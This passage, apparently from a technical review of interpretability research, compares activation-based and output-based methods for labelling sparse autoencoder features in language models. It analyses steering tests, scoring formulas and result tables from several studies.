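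The negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores also doesn't hold throughout the model. Early layers showed little correlation because their intervention scores were all low. Layer 41 also showed little correlation, and Paulo and colleagues have no clear explanation for that. It is the last layer, where one might expect input patterns and output effects to differ most. The negative correlation is therefore mainly a finding about one fairly late layer of one model, and it would be risky to assume it holds for features in the middle layers.

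### What a low intervention score can mean

A feature can have a coherent effect and still score low. The describing model gets only next-token changes, and the scoring model gets at most eight new tokens. This suits features that promote particular words. A feature that makes an argument more cautious, or a story end sooner, might have a large and consistent effect that barely shows in such short continuations.

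Another kind of feature promotes different tokens after different prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that such a feature can make a coherent causal contribution without one shared logit direction. For example, a hypothetical feature that repeats the most recently mentioned name would promote "Anna" after one prompt and "Smith" after another. Its ten lists of boosted tokens would look unrelated unless the describing model compared each list with its prompt and worked out the rule.

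*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* proposes making the same intervention on a feature in different contexts and measuring how comparable the effects are. This would separate three groups of features: those whose effects recur in the same form, those whose effects vary in a structured way, and those whose effects are scattered. The intervention score can't reliably separate the last two groups, because a feature in either could get a vague description and a low score.

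### Two scores for two different descriptions

The fuzzing and intervention scores are for different explanations of a feature. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the first from activating texts, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the second from changes in the output. Paulo and colleagues did not report how well the first explanation predicts the effect of amplifying the feature, so the experiment does not test whether activation-based labels predict causal effects.

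This leaves out features whose labels describe their activations but not their effects, the case that matters most to someone who wants to steer. In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a feature has a label about bidding but promotes the word "war". The label of such a feature might get a high fuzzing score, and a different description, such as "war", might get a high intervention score. The feature would then appear successful on a plot of the two scores, even though anyone who relied on the label would expect the wrong output.

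A label can also score poorly on fuzzing and still be a good guide to steering. The excerpts given to the labelling model can include the words that follow an activating token, so the model might have labelled the reputation feature "reputation" based on those words. That label could do badly on fuzzing, because the marked tokens themselves are not about reputation, and still correctly predict what amplifying the feature does.

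In most cases, a low fuzzing score is a sign that the label should not be trusted. Paulo and colleagues mostly recovered features that a careful user would have skipped, so their result is better evidence that activation-based labelling overlooks useful features than that it misdescribes the features people choose. They conclude only that low scores on activation-based tests could be due to the existence of output features.

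Paulo and colleagues argue that causal descriptions should hold up better than correlational ones when the kind of text changes. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the prompts used to write a description and those used to score it come from the same population, and all of them end where the feature is naturally active. People who steer a model usually amplify a feature on prompts unrelated to it. Amplifying the reputation feature after "the scandal damaged the company's" may well produce the word "reputation", but amplifying it in the middle of a recipe could do something else.

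In the formula, $z$ does not have to be a description of effects. Using each feature's activation-based label as $z$, and comparing the scores with those for shuffled labels, would have directly measured whether the labels predict the effects of steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made a similar comparison, judging activation-based and effect-based descriptions on the same steered text.

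## Labels from activating examples against labels from outputs, judged on steered text

At the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Gur-Arieh and colleagues presented a comparison of activation-based labels and output-based descriptions for 12,160 features in four language models. They steered each feature and had a judge model try to match each label or description to the text that steering produced. The results measure how well the standard activation-based labels predict the effect of steering, and how much better a description predicts it when its writer has seen output tokens.

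### The features and their labels

Gur-Arieh and colleagues randomly sampled 40 features from every SAE at every layer of three models, which gave 4,160 features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. Some of these SAEs decompose the output of a layer's feed-forward block, or MLP, and others decompose the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They also sampled 2,560 neurons, 80 per layer, from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions.

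For SAE features, the MaxAct labels were the public ones on Neuronpedia. To check them, the researchers wrote new labels for 1,080 features by the same procedure, in which GPT-4o mini sees the five sentences that activate a feature most. The new labels scored 0.48 on the input test described below, and the public ones scored 0.46. The results thus apply to the labels that someone browsing features would read. Labels written from only the strongest activations tend to be too narrow, so the results don't show how well the best possible activation-based label would do.

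The neurons allow a partial check on that. The research group Transluce had written several candidate labels for each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this method MaxAct++, and they compared its labels with plain MaxAct labels they wrote from Transluce's activation data.

### Describing a feature from its output tokens

VocabProj uses only the model's weights. It treats the feature's decoder direction $d_j$ as if it were the final layer's activations and computes

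$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_j)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's last normalisation step and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which converts activations into logits. The result is one number per token in the vocabulary. GPT-4o mini receives the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and summarises their common theme in a sentence. The calculation ignores whatever later layers do with the feature, and VocabProj descriptions are less accurate for features in early layers, which have more layers after them.

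TokenChange includes the later layers. The researchers ran the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, clamped the feature to a high value $m$, and ran it again. For each token $t$ they averaged the change in its logit $\ell_t$ over all prompts $x$ and positions $i$:

$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}_{x,i}\big[\ell_t(x,i \mid z_j = m) - \ell_t(x,i)\big]$$

GPT-4o mini then wrote a description from the 20 tokens at each end of this list.

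A blog post on the work, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a feature from layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B. The inputs that most activate it are "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", while the tokens most associated with its output are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The post interprets this as a feature that activates on events and promotes words for when they happen, as in "election year". The feature's MaxAct label, which is about political events and milestones, is too narrow for the inputs, since funerals and races aren't usually political, and it omits the time words in the output. VocabProj and TokenChange both produced descriptions about periods of time, although TokenChange's also mentioned programming and markup.

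### How the judge tests a description

In the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts ("The explanation is simple:", "I think" and "We"). It wrote up to 25 tokens per prompt at each of four clamping values, chosen to match the strength of the intervention across features, which gave 12 texts per feature. The researchers generated two more sets of 12 by steering two random features. They then gave GPT-4o mini the description and all three sets, and asked it to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

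Two of the four clamping values are negative, so half of the texts in each set come from pushing the feature below zero instead of amplifying it. One published set belongs to a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With positive clamping, the model wrote about a contagious new epidemic, a public health emergency and an invasion of worms in a barn. With negative clamping, it wrote about two films from the 1990s and instructions for software development. The judge was told only about amplification, but it had to find the theme in six texts and ignore the other six.

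In the input test, a description passes if the feature is, on average, more active on sentences that fit it than on sentences that don't. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences of each kind, and each sentence's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. If the feature stays at zero on all ten sentences, the averages are equal and the description fails.

### Output-based descriptions win, but not everywhere

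These are the percentages of features for which the judge picked the right set, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 ± 2.2 | 56.5 ± 2.2 | 54.9 ± 2.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP | 35.1 ± 2.1 | 37.2 ± 2.1 | 40.3 ± 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | 71.8 ± 2.6 | 64.2 ± 2.8 | 72.0 ± 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6 ± 2.9 | 48.2 ± 2.9 | 53.1 ± 2.9 |
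| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 42.8 ± 2.3 | 43.4 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0 ± 2.8 | 38.3 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 45.8 ± 1.9 | 43.8 ± 1.9 |

On Gemma's residual-stream features, VocabProj scores 7.3 points higher than MaxAct, and TokenChange scores 5.7 points higher. Both gaps are probably real, because the uncertainty on such a difference would be only about 3 points even if the two methods' errors were independent. The 1.6-point gap between VocabProj and TokenChange could easily be noise. MaxAct also clearly trails TokenChange on Gemma's MLP features and both output-based methods on the Llama neurons.

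In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results for the output test, MaxAct ties with TokenChange and beats VocabProj by 7.6 points on Llama's residual-stream features, and the three methods are level on GPT-2's residual-stream features. These results don't support their claim that the output-based methods do better on this test for every model and feature type. The largest lead for an output-based method on the output test is 8.9 points. They describe the margins between the methods as often large, up to 15 to 30 points, but margins of that size occur only on the input test, in MaxAct's favour.

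For three of the seven groups, the MaxAct labels were barely better than guessing. The confidence intervals for the MLP features of Gemma and GPT-2 include the chance rate of one third, and the interval for the Llama neurons starts less than two points above it. The output-based descriptions did better on these groups but still failed on most features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features might be harder to steer because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually. But they had matched the strength of the interventions at the output, so weak effects can't be the whole explanation. To reach the target strength, an MLP feature may need to be clamped so far outside its natural range that the text changes without taking on a theme.

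At least for the Llama neurons, labels that fit the activations more closely did little to help the judge recognise the effect. MaxAct++, which chooses among candidate labels by simulation score, raised the input score from 85.6 to 89.8, but the output score rose only from 36.9 to 39.0, which could be chance. VocabProj's output score on the same neurons was 45.8.

### The same descriptions on the input test

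MaxAct has the advantage on the input test in every group.

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 ± 2.2 | 50.1 ± 2.2 | 44.7 ± 2.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP | 50.4 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 1.8 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 ± 2.7 | 18.2 ± 2.2 | 21.4 ± 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 ± 2.9 | 20.2 ± 2.3 | 25.4 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 ± 2.3 | 23.7 ± 2.0 | 25.4 ± 2.1 |
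| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 ± 2.9 | 6.3 ± 1.4 | 6.1 ± 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 ± 1.4 | 71.2 ± 1.8 | 74.0 ± 1.7 |

The last row does not show that neurons are easier to label than SAE features. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so if its label is wrong, it usually stays at zero on all ten sentences and the label fails. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so one set of sentences will have a higher average than the other, and an irrelevant label should pass about half the time. After correcting for these chance passes, a score of 85.6 would correspond to about 71% of labels being informative, and VocabProj's 71.2 to about 42%.

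Llama's residual-stream features have the lowest MaxAct score on the input test and the highest on the output test. Gemini apparently used many of these labels to write sentences that didn't activate the feature, but the judge could often use the labels to recognise the steered text. The Llama neurons show the reverse, with 85.6 on inputs and 36.9 on outputs. Seven group averages with different baselines can't establish how the two scores relate for individual features, but a high average on the input test didn't guarantee labels that predict the effects of steering.

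VocabProj comes within 6.5 points of MaxAct on Gemma's residual-stream features without using any activating texts. This suggests that many of those features activate on words related to the ones they promote.

An experiment on "dead" features, those that never activate in the sample of text used for labelling, supports the same conclusion. MaxAct cannot describe a feature with no activating examples, and in some of the Gemma-2 SAEs up to 29% of features were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features and built prompts from their VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions and token lists. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the residual-stream features, but for only 9.1% of the MLP features. For 73% of the features they activated, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. One of these features had a VocabProj description about gaming and players,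 and amplifying it made the model write about game tutorials, game balance and a night of bowling. The researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature and report no comparison with randomly chosen tokens, so some of these features might have activated on random prompts too.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommend the output-based methods partly because they need little compute. They estimate that labelling all the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B takes $3.9\times10^{16}$ operations with MaxAct, $2.8\times10^{14}$ with VocabProj and $9.9\times10^{13}$ with TokenChange. The TokenChange figure looks far too low, because TokenChange needs a separate amplified run for each feature, while MaxAct can record every feature in one pass over the text. By the paper's rule of thumb, one run over 1,024 tokens takes about $1.2\times10^{13}$ operations, so the stated total would cover about eight features.

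### Estimating how many effects the labels miss

A score of 49.2% doesn't mean that MaxAct labels describe the effects of half the features, because the judge gets a third of its guesses right. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, corrects for this. Suppose that each label either identifies the right set or leaves the judge guessing. If a share $p$ of the labels identify it, the accuracy $a$ and the share $p$ are related by

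$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{3}, \qquad p = \frac{3a-1}{2}$$

For Gemma's residual-stream features, this gives 24% for MaxAct, 35% for VocabProj and 32% for TokenChange, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points. By this estimate, the standard MaxAct labels miss the effects of about three quarters of the features. The informative share of MaxAct labels is 58% for Llama's residual-stream features and 1% for GPT-2's MLP features.

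The calculation also implies that about half of the MaxAct labels that passed on Gemma's residual-stream features did so by chance. Of every 100 features, 24 would pass because of the label and 25 because the judge guessed right. A pass on this test is therefore fairly weak evidence about any one feature, even though the averages over thousands of features are fairly precise.

The formula's assumption is too simple, since many labels must help the judge a little without identifying the text with certainty. For example, if every label gave the judge a 49.2% chance of choosing correctly, every label would help a little but none would identify the text. As long as no label makes the judge do worse than guessing, at most 24% of labels could identify the text with certainty, and at least 24% must help to some degree.

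Some labels probably make the judge do worse than chance. For example, the judge might match a label about bidding to a random feature's text about auctions when the target feature's text is about war. If a further 10% of labels always misled the judge in this way, the informative share would rise from 24% to 29%. If the random features come from the same pool as the target, a judge's preference for the set with the most obvious theme would not change the baseline of one third, because each of the three features is, on average, equally likely to have produced that set.

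The random features also make the test lenient. Their texts will usually be about something unrelated, so a vague label can be enough to pick out the right set. The label "sport" is enough for a judge to tell a set about sport from sets about cookery and tax law, but a user who wants text about football needs a more exact label. Even 24% may therefore overstate how often the labels are exact enough for such a user.

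### Not every miss is the label's fault

By this arithmetic, VocabProj fails on about 65% of the same Gemma features, so most of MaxAct's failures can't be attributed to activating examples alone. The difference between the two methods is a better measure of what labels from activating examples miss. VocabProj descriptions are informative for 11% more of the features than MaxAct labels are, so for at least that share, the effect could be put into words but the MaxAct label missed it. The share could be as high as 35% if the two methods succeed on entirely different features.

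Descriptions that combine the activating examples with both output-based methods give a tighter estimate. The best of these descriptions scored 66.9, which implies that some description is enough to identify the steered text for about half of the features. MaxAct labels are enough to identify it for 24%, so they miss roughly half of the effects that the test shows to be describable. For Llama's residual-stream features, the same calculation gives a miss rate of about 9%. The miss rate therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the SAE.

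Noise in the output test could be one of several causes of the remaining failures. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is fairly noisy, and they tried to compensate with large samples and several prompts. If the judge picked the right set only 90% of the time when it had a good description, the informative shares would rise to 28% for MaxAct and 41% for VocabProj. This kind of noise makes every method look worse but leaves the ratio between the two shares at about 1.5.

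Steering may also have no effect that a reader could recognise in 12 short texts. An SAE feature's activation is never negative on real text, so the six texts with negative clamping come from a state the model never reaches by itself. In the set about epidemics, those texts added only noise. Stronger steering gave similar results, which suggests that weak steering was not the main problem.

Some features might be impossible to describe this way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of positional features, which respond to where a token stands in the text. VocabProj and TokenChange can only list tokens from the vocabulary, and a list of tokens can't express position. If neither MaxAct nor an output-based method identifies a feature's text, the test can't show whether the feature has a subtle effect, an incoherent one, or one that needs a different kind of description.

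### Whether the test favours descriptions made from tokens

The judge was told to look for "literal words" from the description as well as its ideas and themes. That helps a description written from a list of promoted tokens, because steering makes those same tokens more likely. A MaxAct label might name the right concept in different words and lose to a description that contains the exact words.

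TokenChange has a further advantage because its descriptions come from the same intervention as the test, except for the prompts. MaxAct has a similar advantage in simulation scoring. Negative clamping may also help both output-based methods. They give GPT-4o mini the lowest tokens as well as the highest, and clamping a feature below zero should tend to promote the lowest ones. MaxAct labels contain no information about that effect.

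This bias matters less when the test is meant to help someone choose a feature to steer. They want to know which words will appear, so matching words is a fair measure of success. The bias is more serious if the aim is to find out whether activation-based labels capture the concept behind an effect, because a label could name the right concept and still score lower because of its wording.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage isn't overwhelming. TokenChange uses the same intervention as the test but doesn't consistently beat VocabProj, which uses no intervention. MaxAct labels also matched TokenChange on Llama's residual-stream features when the judge had the same instructions.

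The researchers chose between versions of VocabProj by their scores on the input test, so they did not tune it to the output test either. They first compared projections of the decoder and encoder directions on 52 Gemma features, 64 Llama features and 24 GPT-2 features. With the unembedding matrix, the decoder version scored higher in all three models (0.27 against 0.14 for Llama, for example), although the confidence intervals overlap. This is slightly surprising, since the encoder direction determines when a feature activates.

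### Checks with human annotators

Gur-Arieh and colleagues first checked whether GPT-4o mini could stand in for a human judge. Three graduate students did the output test for 100 features, half from Llama-3.1 8B and half from Gemma-2 2B. The researchers then left out each student in turn and tested statistically whether GPT-4o mini's answers matched those of the other two about as well as the left-out student's did, with an allowance of 0.15 in the model's favour. GPT-4o mini met this standard for all three students (p = 0.03).

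This makes it unlikely that the judge was much worse than a person at the task. But the students worked only with VocabProj descriptions, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4o mini judges MaxAct labels more harshly than people would. The judge and the students could also agree and be wrong, if both missed the same subtle effects.

In the other evaluation, which did include MaxAct labels, six graduate students rated how faithfully descriptions of 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B captured what activates each feature and how it affects the output. They rated MaxAct higher than VocabProj on inputs but lower on outputs, and combined descriptions highest on both. The ranking of the methods therefore doesn't depend entirely on one judge model and its instructions.

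When students judged the outputs, VocabProj did slightly worse than the researchers had expected from the automatic test. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of spotting small changes across many texts, and note that GPT-4o mini had done better than the annotators in the earlier check. A judge that gave too much credit for literal matches would produce the same discrepancy. Repeating the first check with MaxAct labels, on the same features and sets of text, would help distinguish the two explanations.

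## Descriptions that combine inputs and outputs, and later two-sided tests

A MaxAct label and a VocabProj description of the same feature often contain different information, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried combining them. The combined descriptions mostly did better on both the input and output tests, although part of the gain may come from giving the judge more words to match. Later studies have scored labels on both inputs and outputs using other metrics and labelling methods. In two of them, labels that fit a feature's activations much better were only slightly better, or no better, at predicting its effect.

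### Pooling the evidence and joining the descriptions

Pooling means giving GPT-4o mini all the raw data at once: the five sentences that activate the feature most, with a value for each token, and the lists of output tokens. The model is instructed to describe in one or two sentences what triggers the feature and what the feature then does. In the worked example, a neuron responds to present-tense verbs ending in "-ing" and promotes words about movement towards something.

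Joining means placing the finished MaxAct, VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions one after another. The researchers also asked a language model to summarise them, but the summaries did worse in every case.

On Gemma-2 2B, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. For residual-stream features, pooling activating sentences with VocabProj tokens raised the input score from MaxAct's 56.6 to 66.9. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report best output scores of about 66 for residual-stream features and 45 to 50 for MLP features. The MLP range is too low for Llama-3.1 8B, where joined descriptions scored 55.5.

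The results for other groups are more mixed. The pooled and joined descriptions in this table use all three methods, and the 95% margins are between 2 and 3 points.

| Features | Input: MaxAct | Input: pooled | Input: joined | Output: best single | Output: pooled | Output: joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
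| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 | 50.2 | 24.4 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 37.2 |

Pooling improved the input score in all three groups, by 16 points for GPT-2's residual-stream features, but barely changed the output scores. Descriptions combining all three methods didn't always outperform single methods, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that they consistently do. VocabProj alone did as well on the output test for GPT-2's MLP features, and joined descriptions did much worse than MaxAct on the input test for both sets of MLP features.

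The neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct were another exception on the input test. MaxAct++, which picks among several activation-based labels, scored 89.8, against 87.2 for the best pooled descriptions. Choosing among several labels improved descriptions of what activates these neurons more than adding output tokens did.

Pooling was generally better on the input test, and joining was generally better on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that length explains this. A longer, more informative description would give the model that writes test sentences more ways to include an activating token, while a concise one would be easier for the judge to match. But GPT-4o mini was told to write only one or two sentences when pooling, whereas joining combines three complete descriptions, so the joined descriptions should usually be longer. Unless GPT-4o mini ignored its instructions, the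 explanation seems to have the lengths reversed.

The tests themselves may explain the pattern better. In the output test, the judge can pick the right set if any one of the three joined descriptions matches it. In the input test, Gemini has to write five sentences from the whole description, and two of its three parts are about words that the feature promotes. An SAE feature usually passes if even one of the five sentences activates it. Joining still lowered the pass rate on Llama's MLP features by 17 points, so for many features Gemini wrote an activating sentence from the MaxAct label alone but not from the three descriptions together. A pooled description is less likely to cause this problem because it identifies which part is the trigger.

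### How much a description gains from length

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions of different lengths, which is a problem for single descriptions as well as combined ones. For example, one feature activates on words such as "Inauguration" and promotes words such as "week". Its MaxAct description has six words, and its VocabProj description has 21. The judge looks for literal words from the description, so a longer description gives it more chances to find a match.

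A rough calculation suggests how far extra chances could go. After correcting for guesses, MaxAct labels identify the steered text for about 24% of Gemma's residual-stream features, and VocabProj descriptions do so for about 35%. If the two succeed independently of each other, the share of features for which at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.24)(1-0.35)\approx 0.51$$

With a one-in-three chance of guessing right on the rest, the expected score is about 67. The best combined descriptions scored about 66, so the whole gain could come from listing two descriptions and letting the judge use whichever fits. If the two tend to succeed on the same features, they would produce less of the gain, and TokenChange's description would have to account for the remainder. In either case, the score is not evidence that a combination identifies effects that all its parts miss.

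This differs from a gain due to length alone, and an experimenter could separate the two by joining three MaxAct labels written from different excerpts. If that also gained 6 to 10 points, the output tokens would explain little of the gain. The results for GPT-2's MLP features suggest it wouldn't, since joining three descriptions there gained nothing over VocabProj alone. Extra words apparently don't help when none of the descriptions fits.

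The gains on the input test need a different control because pooling changed the instructions as well as the evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the combined methods were sensitive to the choice of prompt. Running the pooling prompt with only the activating sentences would show how much of GPT-2's 16-point gain came from the output tokens.

Output tokens can contain a lot of information about inputs. On Gemma's residual-stream features, pooling the VocabProj and TokenChange tokens without any activating sentences scored 53.1, which was 3.5 points below MaxAct. But on Llama's MLP features, the same combination scored 22.6, compared with 56.4 for MaxAct.

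### How the two descriptions relate

To see what combining descriptions adds, Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features, half from Gemma's MLP layers and half from its residual stream. They left out TokenChange because its descriptions often resembled VocabProj's. They sorted the pairs into four groups.

- **Similar (41%).** Both descriptions name the same thing. For a feature in layer 3, both are about genres of storytelling.
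- **Composition (23%).** The descriptions cover different aspects that make sense together. The feature that activates on events and promotes words for when they happen belongs here.
- **Abstraction (23%).** The promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating examples do. For a feature in layer 21, VocabProj gives birdwatching and ornithology in general.
- **Different (13%).** The descriptions have no clear relation. One feature in layer 19 has a MaxAct label about notable locations, organisations and events, and a VocabProj description about self-reflection, purpose and generalisation.

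The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both the input test and the output test, so these figures don't show that labels miss the effect of 13% of features, or of 59%. A MaxAct label that describes the activating texts well but doesn't indicate the effect should usually fail the output test and be excluded. This selection probably makes agreement look more common than it is among features in general.

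The selection is also not very strict, since a judge who guesses will pass a third of descriptions. MaxAct's output score on Gemma's MLP features was barely above that. Some pairs in the "different" group may therefore include a wrong description. For example, TokenChange's description of the layer 19 feature mentions "general", which suggests that VocabProj's description may be an overinterpretation of a list of words like "general" and "generally". With only 100 features, each percentage is also uncertain by 7 to 10 points.

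The experiment on "dead" features also bears on how much a written description adds to a token list. Most of the features that the researchers activated needed only a single listed token, while only 70 of the 576 responded to a sentence that Gemini had written from a description. The comparison is uneven, because there were 150 Gemini sentences per feature and 1,450 token sequences. Even so, the tokens themselves seem to account for most of the activations, and summarising them in a sentence may have lost some information.

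### Labels that improve on inputs but not on outputs

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score a description on four measures, of which three concern inputs. For Clarity, a language model writes texts from the description, and the score is

$$\left|\,2P(a_c>a_n)-1\,\right|$$

where $a_c$ is the feature's activation on one of those texts and $a_n$ its activation on a random text from a large corpus. A score of 1 means that the two kinds of text separate completely. Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts, after a language model has rated whether each one expresses the described concept. Purity falls when natural texts unrelated to the concept also activate the feature strongly.

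These measures can distinguish between different faults. One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" but was labeled only "belt". Sentences about belts don't activate the feature, so it scores low on Clarity. But it scores high on Responsiveness and Purity, because the natural texts that activate it contain the word "belt".

The fourth measure, Faithfulness, tests the output claim. The model continues random passages while the experimenter multiplies the feature's activation by several factors, including negative ones. (For SAE features, they scale the highest activation found in the corpus.) If $R_k$ is the share of continuations that express the concept at factor $k$, and $R_0$ is the share with the feature set to zero, then

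$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{\max\left(\max_k R_k-R_0,\;0\right)}{1-R_0}$$

If 2% of continuations express the concept with the feature off and 30% do at the best factor, Faithfulness is 0.28/0.98, or about 0.29. This is a harder test than picking one set of texts out of three, because the concept has to appear in passages where it would normally be absent.

Puri and colleagues compared several kinds of label on 1,000 SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B. The "unembedding" labels are based on the tokens that a feature promotes, as in VocabProj, and the improved MaxAct labels use a revised prompt and cleaner data.

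| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Improved MaxAct | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Unembedding | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The improved MaxAct labels beat Neuronpedia's on every input measure but were no better on Faithfulness. The unembedding labels did best on Faithfulness despite having the lowest Clarity. Their lead of 0.08 is probably real but not very large compared with the noise, since the same Neuronpedia labels score 0.17 on Faithfulness elsewhere in the paper.

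Other improvements to activation-based labels had similar results. Increasing the worked examples in the prompt from none to 20 raised Clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, while Faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Using 50 activating texts instead of 5, or GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, left Faithfulness at 0.17. A very weak labelling model, Llama 3.2 1B, lowered it to 0.10. So activation-based labels contain some information about effects, but once they are reasonably good, making them more accurate about inputs doesn't seem to add more.

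Faithfulness has weaknesses of its own. Puri and colleagues did not match the strength of the interventions at the output, so a low score can mean that none of the factors suited the feature. Chance can also inflate the score, because it is the best result from several factors. The measure only counts increases, so a label that correctly describes what a neuron suppresses earns no points.

Single neurons in Gemma-2 2B scored 0.025 or less in all four layers tested. Huang and colleagues likewise found no single neuron that changed an answer as predicted when swapped. But multiplying a neuron's activation changes little when the activation is near zero, so the low scores could also be due to weak interventions.

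### Training a labeller on activations alone

A stricter way to test whether better activation-based labels predict effects is to train a model to write them. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEExplainer*, with a reward that uses only activations. They add the feature's decoder direction to the labeller's own activations at a placeholder in the prompt, and the labeller describes it without reading any activating texts.

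The labeller first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each feature, and another model writes four short texts from each candidate. Each candidate's score is the highest activation any of its texts produces. Two rounds of training teach the labeller to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to a plausible one that scored lower.

He and colleagues ran the input and output tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues on 300 new features in each of six layers. Each cell below gives the input score, then the output score. The GPT-5 labels are also from Neuronpedia, whose default labels come from GPT-4o mini.

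| Model and layer | Default labels | GPT-5 labels | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 62.7 / 62.7 | 77.0 / 63.3 | 77.3 / 71.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 31 | 70.3 / 57.3 | 86.3 / 64.0 | 84.3 / 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 49.0 / 69.3 | 63.3 / 70.0 | 68.0 / 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 25 | 56.0 / 69.0 | 77.3 / 75.7 | 77.7 / 77.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B, layer 10 | 67.3 / 64.0 | 72.7 / 62.0 | 82.7 / 67.7 |
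| Gemma-2 27B, layer 22 | 38.3 / 33.0 | 46.7 / 40.0 | 51.0 / 38.3 |

Averaged over the six layers, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o mini adds about 13 points to the input score but only 3 to the output score. A stronger labelling model makes much better use of activating texts, but most of that improvement doesn't help predict the feature's causal effect.

SAEExplainer does better, with average gains over the default labels of about 16 points on inputs and 8 on outputs. The output gains are less certain. On layer 15 of Llama, SAEExplainer scores 6.7 points above the default labels (95% interval 0.7 to 12.7) and 6.0 points above the GPT-5 labels, with an interval that starts at zero (p = 0.058).

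The reward for activations improves predictions of outputs even though it never measures the output. One reason is probably that the labeller reads the decoder direction, which gives it information about the output that a reader of activating texts lacks.

An experiment on layer 15 of Llama helps separate the effect of the reward from that of the decoder direction, because the labeller receives the same direction before and after the reward is introduced. The first round of reward training raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5. Learning what activates a feature therefore helped the labeller predict the feature's effect, but only about a quarter as much as it helped on inputs.

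Selecting labels more strongly for activation can even lower the output score. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from 2 to 6 and then to 10, the labels became better at producing strongly activating texts, but the output score fell each time. They think selecting for the highest activation favours narrow labels that lose the feature's broader meaning. The two scores also diverge with depth in Gemma-2 9B. Between 70% and 90% of the way through the model, the input score stays above 80, while the output score drops to its lowest point.

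Length is a problem here too. For a feature about the Dart programming language, SAEExplainer's label has 30 words and names a library, a file and a class, while the Neuronpedia label has 11 words and mentions only coding and web development. The longer label is more informative, but it also gives a judge looking for literal words more to find. He and colleagues did not control for length, and their check with human annotators covered only inputs.

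### Showing the labelling model an intervention

Pictures may be a good setting for using outputs to help describe inputs, since people can see at once what an intervention changed. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features of image encoders, models that convert pictures into activations. They strengthened or weakened a feature, then used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture.

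One feature was most active on photographs of birds with pale tail feathers. It was unclear from the photographs whether the feature responded to colour, the tail's pose or birds in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which suggested that it responded to colour.

To test an explanation, Gu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Terra two new photographs that were similar overall but differed in how strongly they activated the feature. The model had to choose the photograph with the higher activation, so guessing scores 50%. They compared explanations that used the most strongly activating photographs ("top"), photographs with low activation ("bottom") and the pictures from interventions. These are the percentages of correct answers for 200 features of one encoder, on a dataset of bird photographs.

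| Evidence | One-sentence description | Pictures shown directly |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Top and interventions | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Top and bottom | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| Top, bottom and interventions | 67.1 | 72.9 |

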